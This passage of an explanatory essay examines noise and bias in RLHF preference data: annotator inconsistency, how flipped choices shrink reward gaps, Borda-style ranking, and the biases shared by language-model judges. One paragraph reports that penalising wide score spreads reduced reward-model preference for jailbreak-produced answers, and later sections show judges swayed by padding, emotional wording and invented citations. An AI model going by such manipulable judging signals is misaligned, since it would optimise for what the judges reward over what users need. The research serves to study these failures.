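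In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing data sets for cases where an annotator had accidentally been given the same answer to rate more than once. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers out of 100, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference and 14 to a preference made up on the spot. For instance, an annotator might find a balanced answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model fair on one occasion and evasive on another.

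The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common inconsistency is. When one person rated two nearly identical items, the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20 percent of all such pairs. When the rate is calculated separately for each annotator, the median is 56 percent. Both figures can be correct if a few consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs, but they suggest very different amounts of occasion noise.

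### What a flipped choice does to the score

Suppose that 90 percent of annotators consistently prefer answer A, and that every annotator accidentally picks the answer they don't prefer one time in ten. Each annotator would repeat their choice 82 percent of the time, close to the fingerprint examiners' rate on disputed prints. A would win 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, of the comparisons, and the fitted gap between the two answers would shrink to 1.52, from 2.20 without the accidental choices.

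| Settled preference for A | A's wins with 10% flips | Gap without flips | Gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 100% | 90% | no limit | 2.20 |

Collecting more labels does not fix this, because accidental flips always move a 90 percent share towards 50, whereas the occasion noise in the surveyors' estimates averages out. The order of the answers stays the same as long as people flip less than half of the time.

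The smallest gap in the table shrinks by a fifth, and the 99 percent gap by more than half. An answer that almost everyone rejects therefore looks only moderately worse than its rival. Training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so a smaller gap trains the language model less strongly to avoid the bad answer.

A company that knows the flip rate f can correct for it. The settled share is (observed share − f)/(1 − 2f), which here is (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8, or 90 percent. To estimate f, the company has to show people the same pair twice. The 68 percent in the memory study would correspond to a flip rate of 20 percent. At that rate, a settled share of 90 percent would be observed as 74 percent, and the gap would shrink to 1.05.

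Real flips are also more common on close calls, as the difference between "slightly better" and "much better" pairs shows, so they probably affect clear preferences less than a constant flip rate implies. For this reason, the memory study tested its models only on "much better" pairs. Anthropic had already dropped comparisons in which workers chose the weakest available preference.

### Sixty against forty

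Stable pattern noise can change the order of the answers as well as the gaps between their scores. Suppose that 60 percent of annotators always rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent always rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to B and A to C, but B gets the highest score.

| Answer | Average rank | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score (C set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
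| A | 1.8 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 1.6 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 2.6 | 20% | 0 |

B wins more often overall because it beats C every time and loses to A only 60 percent of the time. From these scores, the formula predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, but 60 percent actually prefer A. If the annotators had never seen C, the reward model would have scored A higher than B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in general, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their average share of wins. Voting theorists call this order the Borda count. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small correction that doesn't affect the order. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

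B may well be the better choice here, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent rank A last. But nobody decided to use this rule, and it ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students. Suppose 80 percent of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point, while 20 percent gain 10 points. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but answers that include the information lose 80 percent of comparisons, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out.

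Averaging people's ratings would preserve the strength of these preferences, but ratings bring back level noise. Inconsistent choices restore a little of the lost information, since people who barely care change their minds more often than people who care a lot. But the fitted formula gives the same result whether one person picks A three times in four or three people in four always pick A.

The Borda count also rewards strategic ranking. If the 60 percent in the example pretended their ranking was A, C, B, then B's average rank would worsen to 2.2 and A would win with 1.8. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but customers who want an assistant to share their politics might do it.

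Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the example, A's distribution would have two peaks, one from the people who love it and one from those who rank it last, while B's would be narrow. They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, where some labels rewarded helpful answers and others penalised harmful ones, and the reward model could not see which instruction an annotator had received. They could use the spread of scores to identify where the two goals conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide spread greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into helping with something harmful.

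This method does not require knowing who gave which label. Other methods do, because they fit the Bradley-Terry formula with separate parameters for each annotator. A simple version multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a number for each annotator, which is near zero for someone who chooses almost at random. This can model an erratic annotator but not one with different tastes, who needs their own set of scores and so has to supply many more labels. The memory study instead gave its reward model some facts about the user along with the question and the answer, so that the model could account for some of the differences between people.

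### Whether to remove the differences

Kahneman counted differences between people's judgements as noise only if those people speak for an organisation that should have a single voice. Annotators meet this condition only in part. An assistant should give every user the same answer to an arithmetic question, so annotators who prefer the wrong answer are making errors. But it need not give everyone equally long or equally cheerful answers. On contested moral questions, companies must choose between one voice and several, and those that take a majority vote among annotators choose one voice without discussing it.

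Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers who want to represent different values have not first checked which labels reflect values, and that some do not. They propose showing annotators some items again, rewording others and varying the order of the answers. They would give less weight to labels that fail every check and treat labels that pass as real preferences, even when they conflict.

Consistency checks cannot detect annotators who understand the instructions differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent. The remedy is a clearer question. Agreement rose when *Safe RLHF* separated helpfulness from safety, which suggests that better questions can remove some of the stable disagreement. Researchers who treated all of it as a conflict of values would mistake the effects of their own unclear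 instructions for differences in values.

Critics argue that better statistical models, such as those with separate parameters for each annotator, can handle unreliable labels. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency biases the results. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

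Part of this link could be arithmetic. Someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to differ from their earlier rating, so strict annotators will look consistent whatever the quality of their judgement. Filtering by consistency would then select for strictness. The same risk applies to *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which had people choose suitable actions for a robot and repeated 20 of its 1,800 scenarios. It weighted each person's choices by how consistently they answered the repeats, so a person who always followed a crude rule would get full weight.

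Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering helps the finished model, and OpenAI reported in 2020 that leaving out the workers with poorer agreement had not helped. Having three people judge each pair did raise agreement with researchers, from 72 percent for a single labeler to 77 percent for the majority choice.

### Language models as judges

A cheaper option is to let another language model choose between the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, where a thousand comparisons by 2026 language models cost between $0.31 and $7.28. They used 439 pairs of answers from public preference data sets and sent each model every pair twice.

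| AI judge | Same choice both times | Agreed with the data set's preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.4% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.1% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.7% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | 95.9% | 56% |

All of these models repeated their choices far more often than the ten people in the memory study, although the people judged different pairs and had a three-day wait. The last row shows that consistency is a poor guide to quality, since GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated nearly all its choices but was barely better than chance at picking the preferred answer. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a 2025 experiment in which language models also repeated their decisions much more consistently than people, but often reacted more sharply to small changes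 in a scenario. Repeating identical questions therefore overstates how consistent a model is on nearly identical ones.

Some occasion noise remains even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four AI judges ten times at that setting, and between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of their verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. For the main judge, about 40 percent flipped on the items where its verdict ever changed. Its ranking of the ten tested models hardly changed from run to run because the flips averaged out. Changing the judge made a bigger difference. The main judge reproduced 12 of 15 expected orderings between models in every run, but only 8 held for every judge.

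Other measurements also show that AI judges differ from one another much more than each one varies between runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German test for public-sector uses, the standard deviation between three AI judges was two to four times that of one judge run ten times. Squaring these figures shows that occasion noise makes up roughly 6 to 18 percent of the variance, compared with about two thirds for fingerprint examiners on disputed prints. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), fixed differences in how generously models score accounted for most of the variance in benchmark results. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven companies scored the same texts, and differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4 percent of the variation in scores.

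Models differ in more than how generous they are. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four language models sort rules into those that a fixed computer check could settle, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", and those that need judgement, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on rules from the EU AI Act and American financial regulation. GPT-4o was the least likely of the four to call a regulatory rule checkable, but the most likely to do so when the rules were for an AI agent. This is pattern noise, which no single correction for GPT-4o's leaning would remove.

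Using several models should cancel some of this pattern noise, but only the part they don't share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, most of them now superseded, judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula for correlated forecasters, the nine carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges on this sentence task and about 2.0 on a set of preference pairs. When all nine agreed on the sentence task, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Weighted voting and other refinements closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

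Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The comparison favours people, because the majority of 100 human annotators defined the right answer, so an error that most people share counted as correct. *SynthAVE* (2026) found similar dependence among 21 AI judges of shopping data, which together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps slightly more than adding another prompt for the same model.

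Lukassen and colleagues looked for the shared errors directly by adding details that should not affect the verdict. The best-known bias of AI judges, choosing an answer because of its position on the page, had almost disappeared in the 2026 models. But these models judged a better answer less favourably when the researchers padded it, and emotional wording and invented citations also changed their verdicts. On pairs of correct answers where one was clearer, such details cut the average accuracy of the five newer models from 94–98 percent to 77–84 percent.

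Some of these reactions may be sound, since the citations were fake and sometimes implausible, and the emotional rewriting may have made the answers less clear. Whatever the cause, the judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. How easily a prompt changed these models' verdicts had a correlation of 0.95 with how easily it changed the language models' verdicts. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7 percent of their choices, yet rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

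If a company trains a reward model on such verdicts, it can buy enough of them to remove nearly all the occasion noise, but not the biases that the judges share. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever the judges like, so it could learn a flat tone or leave out citations that readers would want. A company that used a decision model's probability as a reward would also train on shifts too small to change the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical typed decision model often kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 10 points.

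Checking one AI judge against another does not reliably reveal a bias they share. On the AI agent's rules, Rhodes's four models all made the same mistake, calling rules checkable when they needed judgement. When Rhodes added a reference judge, its agreement with the panel rose from 30 to 77 percent across groups of rules, but the share of rules that a fixed check could actually settle did not change.

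People can serve as the outside check, but one person's rating is a noisy standard. A steadier judge can match a crowd's average better than most of its members do. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 AI answers, with about five ratings for each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single worker scored 0.320 against the average of the others, and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.583 against the workers' average.

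The results differ when only the user knows what a good answer is. In the memory study, AI judges chose the answers that used personal facts much more often than the users themselves did. Given the same facts, an AI judge predicted 59.6 percent of the users' clear preferences, and existing reward models averaged 58.8 percent. A reward model trained on other users' choices predicted 72.8 percent.
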